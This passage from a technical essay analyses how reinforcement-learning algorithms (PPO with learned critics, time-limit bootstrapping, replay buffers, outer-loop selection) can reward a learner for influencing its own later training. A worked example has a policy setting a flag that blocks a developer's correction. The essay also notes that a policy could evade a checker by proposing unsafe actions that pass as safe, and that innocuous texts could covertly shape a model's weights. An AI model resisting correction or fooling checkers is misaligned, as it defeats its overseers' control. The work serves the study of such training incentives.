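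*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a method that uses separate models to write the training data (the teacher) and to train on it (the student). Both start as copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The teacher writes maths problems with answers, and the student does ten steps of reinforcement learning on them. The teacher is then rewarded for the student's improvement on real problems that the teacher never sees and that the original model failed in all 128 attempts.

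After each trial, the student returns to its previous parameters unless the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, in which case an improved student becomes the new starting point. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, Sundaram and colleagues report a fourfold improvement in the share that the student solved in one attempt. The teacher's problems could help even when most of its answers were wrong. Its reward depends on how its data affects the student, and in this case correct answers mattered less than well-formed problems of suitable difficulty.

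The most precise control so far comes from Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. One language model, the generator, rewrites Wikipedia articles, and another, the target, trains on the results. If $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the target after training on the dataset $D$, and $\Phi$ is some measurement of it, the generator's objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big].$$

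Scoring whole datasets this way would need a complete training run for every reward. Thrush and colleagues instead give each text $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ in the target's training and calculate $\partial\Phi/\partial w_i$, how much the final measurement would change if that text counted for slightly more. They use this value as the reward for writing the text. They prove that the resulting gradient approximates the gradient of the full objective if the target is trained with large batches and a step size that is small relative to the number of steps. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments needed Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, to work.

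In one experiment, $\Phi$ measured how closely the changes in a 21-by-21 block of the target's weights matched a QR code. After 200 rounds, the changes caused by the generator's texts formed a code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once because it took so much compute. In smaller experiments, the generator learned to draw the number 67 in the target's weights. Only the version of the method that used the most compute got all 42 pixels right, and it needed a second run with different articles. The texts still looked like normal rewrites of Wikipedia, so a person reading them would not have noticed their effect on the target.

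In another experiment, $\Phi$ measured how well the target predicted a random-looking string of 32 characters. The generator learned to write the string without ever having seen it. A version that rewarded every text according to the target's overall performance never learned any part of the string. Fine control over an update apparently requires the outer loop to trace the result back to individual texts.

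The target starts again from the same parameters in each round, so the generator never affects its own training. Some newer systems keep the changes. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model chooses which of its layers to update for each new text, and the changed model makes the next choice. The researchers collect better and worse choices from a series of these updates and use them to train the model as it was at the start of the series. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that changes its weights directly, without gradient descent. The system keeps the change if it improves performance on a hidden set of problems, and the changed model writes the next program. This check selects for performance immediately after each change, which need not make the model better at writing later programs.

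Outer loops can also reward influence over later behaviour without changing an agent's weights. *Meta-TTL* (2026) trains the instructions for a second model that rewrites the agent's prompt between attempts, so the agent's earlier attempts affect how it behaves in later ones.

### Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

Most developers use a simpler selection method. They save *checkpoints*, copies of a model's parameters at different points in training, and may also train several times with different settings. They then keep the copy with the best score. Sundaram and colleagues, for example, evaluated their teacher after 200 rounds on one dataset and 170 on another, when its rewards had levelled off. They also reported results for the promoted student with the best validation score.

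Checkpoint selection is an outer loop of the same kind as population-based training (PBT). The score comes after many updates, so it includes any benefit that earlier behaviour gained by influencing them. There seem to be no experiments on whether ordinary checkpoint selection reveals such an incentive, but a comparison with PBT suggests the effect is usually weak.

One reason is the number of candidates. If a useful form of steering arises by chance in 1% of training runs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten runs contains it, and with 1,000 runs it is nearly certain. Checkpoints from the same run add less variety than separate runs. If a behaviour shaped the updates early in a run, all later checkpoints share its effects, so choosing among them can't select for or against it.

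Even when the candidates differ, the score may be only weakly related to steering. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If steering has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, the selected model will steer only about 0.15 standard deviations more than the average candidate. Choosing the best of 1,000 would raise that difference to about 0.32.

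PBT is stronger mainly because it repeats the selection. Under the same assumptions, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth raises the population's average amount of steering by about 0.056 standard deviations. Three rounds raise it slightly more than a single choice among ten models does, and further rounds add more as long as training produces new differences between the learners. When a developer picks a checkpoint at the end of training, the effect accumulates only if training continues from that model and the developer selects again, which may happen only a few times.

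Whether the outer loop rewards this influence also depends on which data developers use to score the model. A news recommender that has driven away unpredictable readers will score higher if its developers grade it on current clicks. If they grade every candidate on the same archive of clicks from before training began, it gains nothing from having changed its audience, and it may do worse because it has learned less about the readers who left.

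## Learned critics and bootstrapping in PPO

Outer loops let later reward affect earlier behaviour by comparing whole learners. A learned critic can have a similar effect within a single learner, because its estimate of future return may include reward that later versions of the policy will earn. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a learned critic, and whether PPO's updates favour behaviour that influences later updates depends mainly on how it handles the point where the training data end.

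### One round of PPO

A plain policy-gradient method takes one step per batch of data, because repeated steps on the same batch often damage the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO to take many steps per batch without this damage (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

Each round starts with a *rollout*, in which the policy acts for a fixed number of steps (2,048 in the PPO paper's tests with simulated robots) while its parameters stay the same. The critic $V(s)$ estimates the future return from each recorded state. The algorithm uses these estimates and the rewards to calculate an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It then makes ten passes over the rollout in batches of 64 steps, for a total of 320 gradient steps, and the new policy collects the next rollout. No new data comes in during those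 gradient steps, so the update boundary that matters here is the one between rollouts.

PPO usually calculates the advantage by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

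Each $\delta$ compares the critic's prediction before a step with the reward plus the critic's prediction after it. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula uses one observed reward and takes the rest from $V(s_{t+1})$. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. This gives the right discounted gradient on average, however bad the critic is, but it is noisy. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise but biases the gradient if the critic is inaccurate. The PPO tests used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the weight on each later $\delta$ halves about every 11 steps.

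Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the critic's later predictions only if the episode finishes within the rollout. If the rollout stops partway through an episode, at step $T$, one prediction remains:

$$\hat{A}_t = \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\Big) - V(s_t) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T)$$

The term $V(s_T)$ stands in for all the reward after the rollout.

The gradient steps increase the clipped objective

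$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. At the first gradient step $\rho_t = 1$, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the advantage in place of the return. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a good action has become 20% more likely, and further decreases once a bad one has become 20% less likely. On seven robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

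Clipping changes how fast the policy learns, but not which actions have positive advantages. An action that starts at a probability of 1% and becomes 20% more likely each round takes about 22 rounds to reach 50%.

The same passes also train the critic, typically towards its old prediction plus the advantage. Since the advantage may contain $V(s_T)$, the critic learns partly from its own estimates. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as combining a clipped ratio, a learned critic and GAE.

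### When credit can cross an update

PPO calculates advantages before it changes any parameters, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. The rollout contains no rewards from after the update, so those rewards can affect an action's advantage only through the critic.

If every episode finishes before the update and the world then resets, PPO gives an action no credit for rewards that come after the update. The value after the final step is zero, and later versions of the policy run in a world that earlier actions haven't changed. The incentive to influence updates therefore stays hidden under PPO, as it does under REINFORCE.

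Now suppose that the task continues after the update and an action changes the environment in a lasting way. The new policy acts in the changed environment, and its rewards train the critic's estimate for the changed states. The next time an action makes a similar change, $V(s_T)$ includes what the critic learned from the earlier occasions. The action therefore gets credit, before its own update, for how well policies did after similar actions in the past.

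This requires the change to outlast the update and affect later reward. The change must also be visible in the critic's input, because otherwise the critic will assign marked and unmarked states the same value. Finally, the data must include both kinds of state after updates, so that the critic can learn how their values differ.

For a worked example, suppose that the developers follow each PPO update with a separate correction, which removes a habit that the reward function mistakenly pays for. The corrected policy therefore earns less. At the last step of a rollout, the policy can take an action that costs 0.1 and sets a flag that blocks the correction. The later value is 1.0 with the flag and 0.5 without it. (If the flag also blocked PPO's own update, that update could not reinforce the action.)

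If the episode ends there, taking the action gives −0.1 and not taking it gives 0, a difference of −0.1. If the task continues and the critic is accurate, taking it gives $-0.1 + 0.99 \times 1.0 = 0.89$ and not taking it gives $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, a difference of +0.395. For a policy that rarely takes the action, $V(s_t)$ is close to the value of not taking it, so each difference approximates the action's advantage.

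An episode that ends without resetting the world is a less obvious case. Suppose the flag survives into later episodes, and the critic has learned from those episodes to value flagged states 0.5 higher. Within the current episode, the flag makes no difference to reward. If $m$ more actions follow before the episode ends, the GAE formula still adds

$$0.5\,\gamma(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^m}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

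to the advantage of setting the flag. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this approaches 0.42 in a long episode and exceeds the cost of 0.1 once five or more actions follow. With $\lambda = 1$, it is exactly zero.

| How the data end | $\lambda$ | Advantage of setting the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends right after the action | Any | −0.10 |
| The task continues after the rollout | Any | +0.40 |
| The episode ends much later, but the flag survives | 0.95 | +0.32 |
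| The episode ends much later, but the flag survives | 1 | −0.10 |

These figures are calculated from the update rule, not taken from published results. In the third row, the episode's final value is zero, but the critic still raises the action's credit because flagged states led to high returns in other episodes. The final zero cancels only part of that credit, since GAE gives more distant steps less weight. A true ending therefore isolates one update from the next only if the world also resets or the advantage uses complete observed returns.

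The credit also shrinks the longer the flag takes to appear in the critic's input. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a 20-step delay multiplies the credit by $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, in addition to ordinary discounting.

### Time limits

Developers often stop simulated episodes after a fixed number of steps to give the learner more varied starting points. The algorithm can treat the cutoff as a true ending and assign zero value to what follows, or it can add the critic's value estimate for the last state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends the first for tasks with a real deadline and the second for tasks that should continue indefinitely.

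For a single-step target $y$, the second option is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.} \end{cases}$$

Their tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how much this choice matters. In one test, PPO treated the time limit as a true ending, and the policy's input included the time remaining. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, because the extra distance added to its reward and the fall afterwards didn't reduce it. In another test, PPO added the critic's estimate of future reward at the limit. After training on episodes of only 300 steps (the paper's introduction says 200), the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

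A small gridworld gives a similar result for Q-learning. The learner had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20. It headed for the nearer goal when it treated the time limit as the end of the episode and had no information about the remaining time. When it bootstrapped at the limit, it always headed for the goal worth 50, ignoring the time limit. Pardo and colleagues also found that, in the first case, the learner's value estimates included goals it had no time left to reach. They note that REINFORCE avoids this problem because it uses complete returns.

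These experiments show that bootstrapping can train a policy for reward beyond the end of every training episode, but they do not test whether a learner exploits its effect on an update. If the world resets after every time limit and no episode runs across an update, the critic never receives data from a flagged state after an update. It can then estimate the return of a longer episode under similar policies, but it has no information about the benefit of blocking a correction.

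Episodes often run across updates. If a rollout is 2,048 steps and each episode runs to a 300-step limit, six full episodes fit into the rollout and a seventh is still running when the rollout ends. If the next policy continues that episode, the critic can learn how a change made before the update affects reward afterwards. The change also has to last long enough to be useful in the episode's remaining steps.

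Readers can't always tell from a published description how a system handles time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that often reached the limit. It also notes that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented. Two systems described as "PPO" may therefore differ in whether credit can cross an update.

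### How accurate the critic has to be

In the flag example, the action's advantage becomes positive once the critic values flagged states about 0.101 higher, since $0.99 \times 0.101 \approx 0.1$. The critic therefore needs to learn only about a fifth of the true difference of 0.5.

Until the critic's estimates reflect the action's benefit, however, PPO makes the action less likely. The critic is then trained on fewer examples of the action, which may almost disappear before the estimates include its benefit. An incentive that would be apparent with a perfect critic can therefore have no visible effect in an actual training run.

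Collecting data from several environments in parallel doesn't necessarily help, because all of PPO's copies share the same parameters and a blocked correction affects every copy. The critic may therefore have to compare one round with another, but standard PPO discards each rollout after using it. The difference between rounds is then recorded only in the critic's weights, where training on the current round can overwrite it.

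Measurements of real critics suggest that their errors can be large compared with such a difference. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2020) found that on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the critic predicted its training targets well, but its estimates were off from the true values by about 50%. If the critic in the flag example halved both values, the advantage would still be about +0.15. If it instead valued flagged states at 0.55 and got the others right, the advantage would be about −0.05. The sign depends on the error in the *difference* between the two states, and the average error is a poor measure of that.

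Even these inaccurate critics helped training considerably, since agents without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. Yet with the usual 2,000 or so steps per update, Ilyas and colleagues found that the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes not at all or negatively. The match worsened as training progressed and on harder tasks. Over a short run, this noise could easily drown out a weak incentive to influence updates, but a consistent push in the expected update can still accumulate over a long run.

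### PPO beside Empirical Sarsa

Empirical Sarsa is the closest tabular counterpart to PPO. It accounts for a supervisor's interference in later steps but not in the current one. Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO, so the comparison is based on how the two updates work.

PPO trains its critic on the rewards that follow executed actions, so the critic gives a lower value to a state in which a supervisor often forces low-reward actions. That value enters the advantage of any action leading to the state, so PPO learns to avoid the state. Unlike Q-learning's update, this calculation doesn't assume that the agent will be free to choose the best action later. PPO should therefore have a state incentive, as A2C's behaviour in Off-Switch also suggests.

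In Simulation-Oversight, PPO should converge to the same policy as Empirical Sarsa, which is to choose Sim and exploit there, because the advantages of actions in Sim don't include the loss from a forced abort in Real.

PPO differs from Empirical Sarsa in the *actor*, the part that changes the action probabilities. Empirical Sarsa stores a value for each executed action and picks the action with the highest value. PPO multiplies the advantage by the score of whichever action the developers recorded, so it has the same logging problem as REINFORCE.

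When the data contains intended actions, PPO can learn to propose actions that get past a filter, but Empirical Sarsa has no incentive to do so.

When PPO's updates use the executed actions, the baseline biases the average update. The inverting bandit has only one state, so an accurate critic predicts the policy's average reward. The first gradient step in each PPO round is then the same as for REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline. With small steps, PPO should therefore also drift towards the mixture of arms with the lowest average reward, whereas Empirical Sarsa always chose the first arm.

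The analogy therefore works for predicting which *states* PPO will seek or avoid, but is unreliable for predicting which action it will favour in a state where the supervisor interferes. The convergence theorem for Empirical Sarsa also doesn't cover neural networks.

### Masks, replacements and projections

Several experiments have trained neural-network policies with modified actions, but to make learning faster or safer rather than to study incentives. They are useful here mainly because they compare ways of computing the update.

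In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used PPO to train an agent to harvest resources in a small strategy game. Many commands are invalid, such as orders to a unit that doesn't exist. On the largest map, a randomly chosen square has only a 0.35% chance of containing a unit the agent can command.

They compared a penalty for invalid commands with a mask that blocks most of them. The standard version computes the gradient from the masked probabilities. A "naive" version samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones, which is the same mistake as treating a supervisor's executed action as the policy's own choice. The table gives average returns over four runs. The penalty column shows the best result from four penalty sizes, including zero.

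| Map | Penalty | Standard mask | Naive mask | Standard mask, removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the larger ones, agents trained with penalties took 0.4% to 3.4% of training to find their first reward, compared with less than 0.1% for agents with a standard mask.

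The naive mask earned high returns despite its incorrect gradient, but its policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training period to reach the target score, while the standard mask needed 18%. The average-score calculation suggests why the policy changed more. The unmasked policy starts with nearly all its probability on invalid commands, which almost never appear in the data. When an update makes a recorded command more likely, nearly all the added probability comes from invalid commands, so the unmasked policy changes a great deal.

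That error is fairly harmless in this game, because the mask depends only on the state and the developers are happy for the policy to learn which commands are valid. In the inverting bandit, however, the supervisor responds to the policy's probabilities, and the same error moves the policy towards lower reward. Good results with a naive mask therefore don't show that recording executed actions is safe with other kinds of supervision.

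The last column shows how much the policies depended on the mask. Without it, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to 17, and the agent chose an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. This is expected, since the update sends no gradient to masked actions. The policy still did better than those trained with penalties. However, a developer who removes such a safeguard after training should not assume that the agent has learned to avoid the actions it blocked.

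*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two methods that change an unsafe action after the policy proposes it. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action, chosen at random or by a backup controller. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three methods kept the system safe during training, as their designs guarantee. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

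They suggest that recording the proposed action suits on-policy methods such as PPO, and that recording the executed action may suit off-policy methods better. Of the 21 general-purpose methods they list, including their own, nine record the proposed action, six record it with an added penalty for triggering the safeguard, and only two record the executed action alone.

Replacement and projection also change which actions the learner tries. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe region, so the agent tries actions there disproportionately often. A backup controller similarly adds trials of its preferred action, while random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions. Recording the proposed action keeps PPO's average score at zero in all these cases, but it doesn't supply the missing information about safe actions that the combined system rarely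 executes.

Adding a penalty for each safeguard intervention improved training performance in the benchmark. The penalty also gives the policy a direct incentive to avoid intervention. In these tests, the safeguard is a formal check that may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by proposing safe actions. If a person or a learned filter does the checking, the policy can also avoid the penalty by proposing unsafe actions that the checker mistakes for safe ones.

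## Replay buffers and data from earlier policies

PPO discards each rollout after one round of training. Many other algorithms keep old experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly, so a single update can mix data from many versions of the policy. Reuse gives each action more influence over later updates, but it doesn't by itself reward the action for that influence. However, an algorithm that pools rewards earned by different versions can credit an action for later benefits, even with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop.

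### What a replay buffer stores

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the buffer used by DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari games. The buffer keeps the latest million records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After every four new steps, the algorithm updates the network on 32 records drawn at random, so it uses each record eight times on average. A record stays in the buffer for 250,000 updates, so the action in it can affect the network long after the policy that chose it has changed.

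Reusing a record gives its action more influence over the parameters, but doesn't by itself create an incentive to use that influence. Suppose REINFORCE used every record eight times instead of once. Each record would move the parameters further, but its return would be the same every time, so the action would still get no credit for improving later policies.

Bootstrapping complicates this, because the record contains the next state but not its value, which the algorithm recalculates at each replay from its current estimates. When an agent sets the correction-blocking flag, PPO calculates that action's advantage only once, perhaps before the critic has any data on what flagged states are worth after an update. An actor-critic method with a replay buffer can reuse the same record after the critic has learned the higher value of flagged states, and the action then gets an advantage of about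 +0.4. Schaul and colleagues similarly justify replay in general by noting that some experiences become useful only when the agent has learned more. Replay can therefore make it easier to learn an incentive that bootstrapping already reveals.

### A myopic learner that cooperates

Krueger and colleagues found a failure that doesn't require bootstrapping. They ran a myopic Q-learner, without an outer loop, on a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting gives 1/2 more reward immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. With a discount factor of 0, the learner should have defected, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

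In a larger set of 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers don't prove that it would last forever. The result also depended on an unusual start, in which the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and set its previous action to cooperate. Without this kind of start, every agent learned to defect, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

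The learner had no replay buffer, but it estimated each action's value as the average of all the rewards that action had ever received, which is the same estimate an unlimited buffer would give. It explored by choosing between the two actions at random 10% of the time, so it took its preferred action 95% of the time. Most cooperative actions followed another cooperative action and earned 0 while the learner preferred to cooperate, and most defections followed another defection and earned −1/2 while it preferred to defect. Each action's average combined rewards from both kinds of period.

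The published estimates fit this explanation. In the cooperating runs, both actions had values of about −0.07. The long-run average reward in this environment is minus half the share of defections, so these values imply that the agents defected 14% of the time, which matches the reported behaviour. The reward table also implies that only 43% of those defections came right after a cooperative action, compared with the 86% expected if the learner had defected at a constant rate.

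Most defections came in streaks. When a learner's estimate for defecting rose above its estimate for cooperating, it switched to defecting. The first defection usually earned 1/2, but each one after that earned −1/2, which lowered the estimate for defecting until the learner switched back. With context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, no run was mostly cooperative, because a learner no longer inherited the effects of its own previous action.

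### How pooling reverses a comparison

A buffer with data from just two policy versions is enough to produce the error. Suppose half the records come from a version that cooperates 95% of the time and half from one that defects 95% of the time, and that each has run long enough for its starting state not to matter. The average rewards below follow from Krueger and colleagues' reward table and are not published results.

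| Source of the records | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative version | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting version | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both together | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 within each version, and also after either previous action. But in the pooled data, cooperating looks better by 0.31, because 95% of the cooperative actions come from the first version, which usually starts each step from the better state. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

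A policy gradient that reuses the records without correction makes the same mistake. The average reward in the buffer is −0.25. If the algorithm subtracts this as a baseline and the current policy defects with probability $p$, the average update to the parameter that controls defecting (its log-odds) is

$$\tfrac12(-0.405+0.25)(1-p) + \tfrac12(-0.095+0.25)(-p) = -0.0775.$$

The update makes cooperation more likely, whatever the current policy is.

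The versions have to differ a good deal for this to happen. Let $m$ be the average rate of cooperation in the buffer and $v$ the variance of that rate between versions. Cooperating then looks better than defecting by

$$\frac{v}{m(1-m)} - \frac12.$$

With two equally represented versions whose cooperation rates average 50%, this is positive only if the rates are further apart than about 85% and 15%. At 60% and 40%, defecting still looks better by 0.46. A larger delayed benefit lowers the threshold. If cooperating raised the next reward by 10 instead of 1, rates of 62% and 38% would be enough. *Buffer Matters* (2026), which studies replay for language models, describes differences between the policies in a buffer as a source of noise. In this example they also cause a bias, which more data would not remove.

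### Credit for changing the parameters

In the dilemma, the later benefit reaches the learner through the environment. With pooling, an action can also get credit for its effect on the learner's own parameters, even if the environment resets after every episode.

Return to the correction that removes a profitable habit, but suppose that each episode now starts afresh. An uncorrected version of the policy earns 1.0 per episode and a corrected version earns 0.5. The blocking action costs 0.1 in either case. If the uncorrected version takes it in 95% of its episodes, the corrected version takes it in 5%, and both contribute equally to the buffer, the pooled averages are

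$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.875$$

for episodes with the action and

$$0.05 \times 1.0 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

for episodes without it. Training on pooled returns would favour the action by 0.35, although it lowers the return of every episode in which it occurs.

This credit is crude because it would go equally to any other habit that was more common in the uncorrected version, even one that blocked nothing. Policies usually improve during training, so habits that spread late in a run can look better than they are. An action that influences updates benefits reliably only if it both improves later versions and remains common in them. Blocking a correction can meet both conditions if the correction would also have made the blocking action rarer.

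Pooling is harmless when the estimate accounts for everything that differs between the versions and affects the reward. If Krueger and colleagues' learner had kept separate values for each previous action, the pooled data would have shown that defecting was better after either one. Q-learning can normally learn from old data because it conditions on the state and doesn't use the old policy's later rewards.

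### Importance weights and matched comparisons

One correction multiplies each record by an *importance weight*,

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the version that produced the record. If the current policy cooperates half the time, each version's usual action gets a weight of about 0.53 and its rare action gets a weight of 10. The weighted average reward is then −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the preference for defecting returns at its true size.

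The denominator must be the action's probability under the policy version that generated the record. Each action appears half the time across the whole buffer, and dividing by that frequency would give every record a weight of 1 and leave the error in place. Developers therefore need to store the action's original probability with the record, or keep the old parameters so that they can calculate it.

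The other correction is to compare only records from the same policy version and the same starting state. Defecting is then better by 0.5 in every comparison. In this example, matching on either one would be enough. Subtracting each version's own average reward, for instance, changes the unweighted policy-gradient update from −0.0775 to about +0.024, which favours defecting.

Matching records only by starting state or only by model version generally isn't enough. Records from the same state can still have different returns because different versions acted afterwards. Records from different versions can also start from different states, as happened in *DORA* (2026), a training system for language models. Responses from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for responses labelled one version older. The older data looked worse because harder problems lead to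 longer responses, which are more likely to finish after an update and so get an older label.

### Truncated weights

A weight of 10 lets a few rare records dominate an update, which makes training noisy. Many algorithms therefore cap the weights. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, train one policy on data from many machines that run slightly older copies of it. Their correction method, V-trace, uses

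$$\rho_t = \min\Big(\bar\rho,\; \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)$$

in both the critic's update and the policy's. They prove that in a tabular problem, the critic converges to the values of a policy in between the old and the current one, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\,\mu, \pi)$. A lower cap keeps this policy closer to the old one.

Truncation can leave enough bias to reverse the preference in the buffer example. If $\bar\rho = 1$ and the current policy cooperates half the time, the weights of 10 shrink to 1. The weighted averages are then −0.132 for cooperating and −0.368 for defecting, so cooperation still looks better. For records from the cooperative version, the in-between policy cooperates 91% of the time instead of 50%. Defecting looks better only if the cap is above about 2.9.

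Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best. In tests on five 3D tasks, with half of each batch drawn from a replay buffer, V-trace outperformed the other corrections on four. On one task it scored 46.9, while training without any correction scored 11.2. Truncated weights can therefore perform much better than no weights without guaranteeing that the algorithm ignores later benefits. The tasks were not designed to detect credit for those benefits.

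The ACER method adds a term to correct the bias from truncation (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Prioritised replay

Schaul and colleagues' own method also uses importance weights, but for a different purpose. It replays surprising records more often. The chance of drawing record $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

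where $\delta_i$ is the gap between the current estimate and the new target, and $\epsilon$ keeps every record's chance above zero. On Atari, this beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. To correct for the uneven sampling, the algorithm gives each record a weight of $(N P(i))^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of records, and raises $\beta$ to 1 by the end of training.

These weights correct for how often the algorithm replays a record, not for how likely the old policy was to take the action. In the buffer example, prioritisation alone reduces the error, because the most surprising records are defections after cooperation and cooperative actions after defection, which reveal the advantage of defecting. Calculating again from the reward table, with $\alpha = 0.6$ (as in one of Schaul and colleagues' versions) and no weights, the estimates settle at about −0.20 for cooperating and −0.30 for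 defecting. At full strength, the weights restore the buffer's original proportions, and the estimates return to −0.095 and −0.405. A system described as using "replay with importance weights" therefore may or may not correct for policy versions.

### Replay in language-model training

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that developers still train language models almost entirely on fresh responses, which they use for a few gradient steps and then discard. Several recent methods reuse responses instead. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, argue that using only fresh data is inefficient when generating it takes a lot of compute. Zhan et al. (2026), in *ExGRPO*, report average gains over training on fresh data of 3.5 points on mathematical benchmarks and 7.6 points on general ones. For models that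 act over many steps, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) instead keeps every update on-policy.

Whether reuse causes a pooling error depends largely on how the method scores old responses. GRPO normally compares several responses to the same prompt from the same version of the model, so the comparison is matched. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store individual responses and favour those with large advantages. They also delete responses above a certain age and include fresh ones in every batch. If an old response keeps the advantage from its original group, that advantage still reflects a comparison within one version of the model.

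Other methods group responses to the same prompt from different policies. ARPO, one of the methods in the survey, adds an old successful response when all the fresh ones fail, and LUFFY adds demonstrations from stronger models. Comparing whole responses is fair if the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a mixed group can also credit harmless habits of the policy that solved the problem, as in the calculation for the blocking action.

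Exact weights are hard to use here because a response may contain thousands of tokens, and its exact weight is the product of the ratios for all of them, as *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Many methods therefore use one ratio per token. According to *REVO* (2026), each ratio corrects only the choice of that token given the tokens before it.

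When training reweights a choice from old data, the return still depends on what the old policy did afterwards. Suppose an old version chose a good method for a maths problem but reached the right answer only 20% of the time, while the current version would do so 80% of the time. Reweighting the choice of method doesn't change the 20% success rate in the data. *COPC* (2026) calls this "advantage staleness" and corrects the advantage as well as the token ratios. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) find in *BRACE* that a critic trained on old responses similarly becomes biased towards the older policy.

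Old data can all come from a single version of the policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) generates a large set of responses from a frozen model, then makes many updates using their stored probabilities. The responses are very out of date by the end of such a stage, but they all come from one version, so differences between versions cannot be mistaken for effects of actions. By contrast, *RLEP* (2025) restarts training from the beginning and mixes the new policy's responses with responses from an earlier, fully trained policy. These two sources may already differ greatly at the first update.

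An age limit reduces these differences if the policy changes slowly. In DORA, three updates improved the model's success rate by at most about 0.34 percentage points. Other aspects of the model's behavior could change faster than the success rate, but policies a few updates apart will usually be much more similar than the two in the buffer example.

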